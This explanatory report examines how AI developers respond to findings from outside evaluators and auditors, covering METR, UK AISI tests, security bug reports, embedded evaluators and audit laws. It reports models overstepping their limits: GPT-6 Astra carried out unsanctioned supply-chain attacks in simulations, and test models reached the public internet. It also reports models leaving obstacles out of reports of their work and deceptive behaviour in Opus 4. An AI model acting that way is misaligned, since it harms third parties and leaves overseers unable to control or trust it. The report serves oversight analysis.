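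The criticism appeared about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. By then the company had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applies to it. METR found fault with the argument rather than the models, so the criticism can still apply to newer models, even though Anthropic could fairly say that the review concerns older ones. A survey that is too small for one model will be too small for the next, so a new model makes this kind of finding out of date only if the company has also changed its method.

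METR has an interest in keeping developers willing to work with it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens, the units of text that AI developers normally charge for. This gives METR more reason to soften a finding than to exaggerate it, which makes an adverse review more credible. In October 2026, five months after the critical review, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given any other evaluator.

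### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a simulated cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded those limits more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

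AISI published its post on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, but the security company Socket had discussed the evaluation by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Since AISI tested the model before release and the results were public within days, OpenAI probably knew the main finding when it launched Astra. The public record does not show when OpenAI received the results.

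OpenAI's system card, by contrast, described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Socket, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks. Both results could be right, because OpenAI used tasks of the kind its staff give the model, whereas AISI built scenarios that resembled recent incidents. Astra could exceed its scope less often than Sol in ordinary use but more often in situations like those incidents. OpenAI's emphasis on its own result therefore doesn't establish that it discounted AISI's because AISI was an outsider.

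AISI acknowledged that its test also had limits. It had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. The model may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently. When the model asked for permission, it received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the behaviour fell substantially when AISI said that anything not listed was out of scope. But Help Net Security reports that complete attacks still happened occasionally.

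OpenAI's best argument for going ahead is that AISI tested the model without the classifiers that customers' version would have. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies need tests with safeguards, to measure whether the protection works, and tests without them, to measure what could happen if it fails. AISI's tests were the second kind. OpenAI had also added monitoring for misbehaviour to the public version, but it reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which is a reason to rely less on the monitoring.

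On the day AISI published, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the model fell short in staying within scope and in describing its work to users. OpenAI therefore withheld one model after its own staff found a fault, but kept another on sale after a government institute found a similar one.

That contrast could suggest that OpenAI trusts its staff more than outsiders, but the cases differ in other ways. Withdrawing a product from customers is harder than not launching one. GPT-6.1 had a second problem, with honesty about its work, and further incidents in September had given OpenAI more reason to worry about models exceeding their limits.

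OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. On 1 December, AISI announced that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The network had no human defenders, and Help Net Security notes that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

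According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards. Anthropic could name a fix that might have removed Opus 4's deceptive behaviour, but a model is unlikely to lose its hacking skill in the last weeks before release. OpenAI's reply therefore depends mainly on how well the safeguards work, which this test did not measure.

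AISI has also made mistakes. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested by AISI and by the security company Irregular had reached the public internet and acted beyond the limits of the tests. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access but had not told the models clearly how they could use it. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including those covering requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. A review is reasonable after an accident, but new terms that make tests less realistic would also make adverse findings easier to dismiss.

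### Two reports of security flaws

The New York Times article reprinted by DT Next describes two cases in 2026 in which outsiders brought OpenAI findings it had not asked for.

In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of a rival's AI model. OpenAI initially objected to their approach. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, and one of them felt the company was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

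Stuckey's remark was about how Hacktron had obtained the finding. A company can fairly object to strangers breaking in, but that has no bearing on whether the flaw is real. In the experiments with Mr Johnson, managers were less willing to act on a warning from an auditor they saw as an opponent, so this kind of irritation could make a company less willing to fix a flaw. It is unclear from the article whether it delayed the repair in this case, and it may have damaged only goodwill.

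In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations on an already compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports, so Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, wrote to friends at OpenAI and to Stuckey. They were responsive, and the report reached the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low.

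This case comes unusually close to the same-content test. Wardle reported the same finding to the official team and then in a personal message, but only the personal message got a quick response. He may have explained the finding's importance better in the message, or the official team may have been about to read his first report. The channel is still the most likely reason for the difference.

OpenAI might defend such a difference by arguing that open reporting programmes attract many worthless reports, while a friend's recommendation is evidence that a report deserves attention. That would justify reading Wardle's report first, but not leaving a serious report from a stranger unread. A researcher who knew nobody at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

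Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised, and thanked them. His claim is compatible with Wardle's account if OpenAI measures its response time from when a report reaches its engineers, while the person who sent it measures from an earlier point.

Developers seem to have treated invited testers better. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by agreement with the company. It found two flaws and at first thought that attackers could not use them. After further work, it combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of outside work that led to security improvements. Because OpenAI chose the example, it doesn't show how the company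 treats most findings. But it does show why testers need enough time, since CAISI would have reported the two flaws as harmless if it had stopped earlier.

### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

The warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came from its own developer. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and could exploit them without human guidance. It offered the model only to approved organisations. Some people doubted the claims because a company can gain customers and investors by convincing the public that its product is extraordinarily powerful.

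Their suspicion was reasonable because Anthropic could benefit from the warning, but Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model. That loss made the warning more believable, like the insider's alarms in the pump example.

AISI, which had no commercial interest in Mythos Preview, ran its own tests of the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These results show that it was wrong to dismiss Anthropic's claims as pure marketing.

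AISI's results support only part of the claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network was small and weakly defended. The tests also did not check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored 71.4% on the same expert tasks, so Mythos Preview was not uniquely capable for long. As with the tester who exaggerated by a fixed amount, it was sensible to believe the broad claim and wait for evidence about its exact size.

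Outsiders have less opportunity to check a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to let AISI test it before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. If a developer refuses a test, the test can't produce an adverse finding for the developer to discount or independent support for its claims.

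### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement, from 15 October. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

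Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded at Anthropic.

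SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also works with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A reader would have good reason to give a favourable finding from Faculty less weight than the same finding from METR.

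OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but cannot ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

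The last rule makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed, but the company could still keep important testimony out of a report. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

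In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce has only six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first project covers a single large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour.

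As far as the published terms show, neither company has promised to respond to an adverse finding, delay a release because of one, or explain why it went ahead with a release despite one.

### What audit laws require

The companies' arrangements are voluntary, and so is the accord they signed with four other firms at the White House in September 2026. Some laws and codes go further. Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days and send the redacted report to a state agency and the attorney general.

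The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while selling a dangerous model. An annual audit may also come months after the release it concerns. Publication will put pressure on a developer that fails, and the attorney general will know of the failure, but the provisions the institute summarises do not require the developer to reply to the auditor.

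Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent evaluators test models for the most serious risks before release, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the test runs without the evaluators' permission. These provisions address several weaknesses that developers can cite as reasons to doubt a finding, but they don't govern what a company does with the result.

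Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company could meet that requirement by naming the evaluator without revealing that the evaluator had advised against the release.

An employee can have a stronger claim to an answer than an outside evaluator because California's SB 53 requires monthly updates. Accident investigators have an even stronger claim, since the US Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB safety recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it listed the recommendations on gpt-oss that it had turned down. Legislators could require such a list for every major release, with the date of each finding, the version it concerned, and the developer's decision and reasons.
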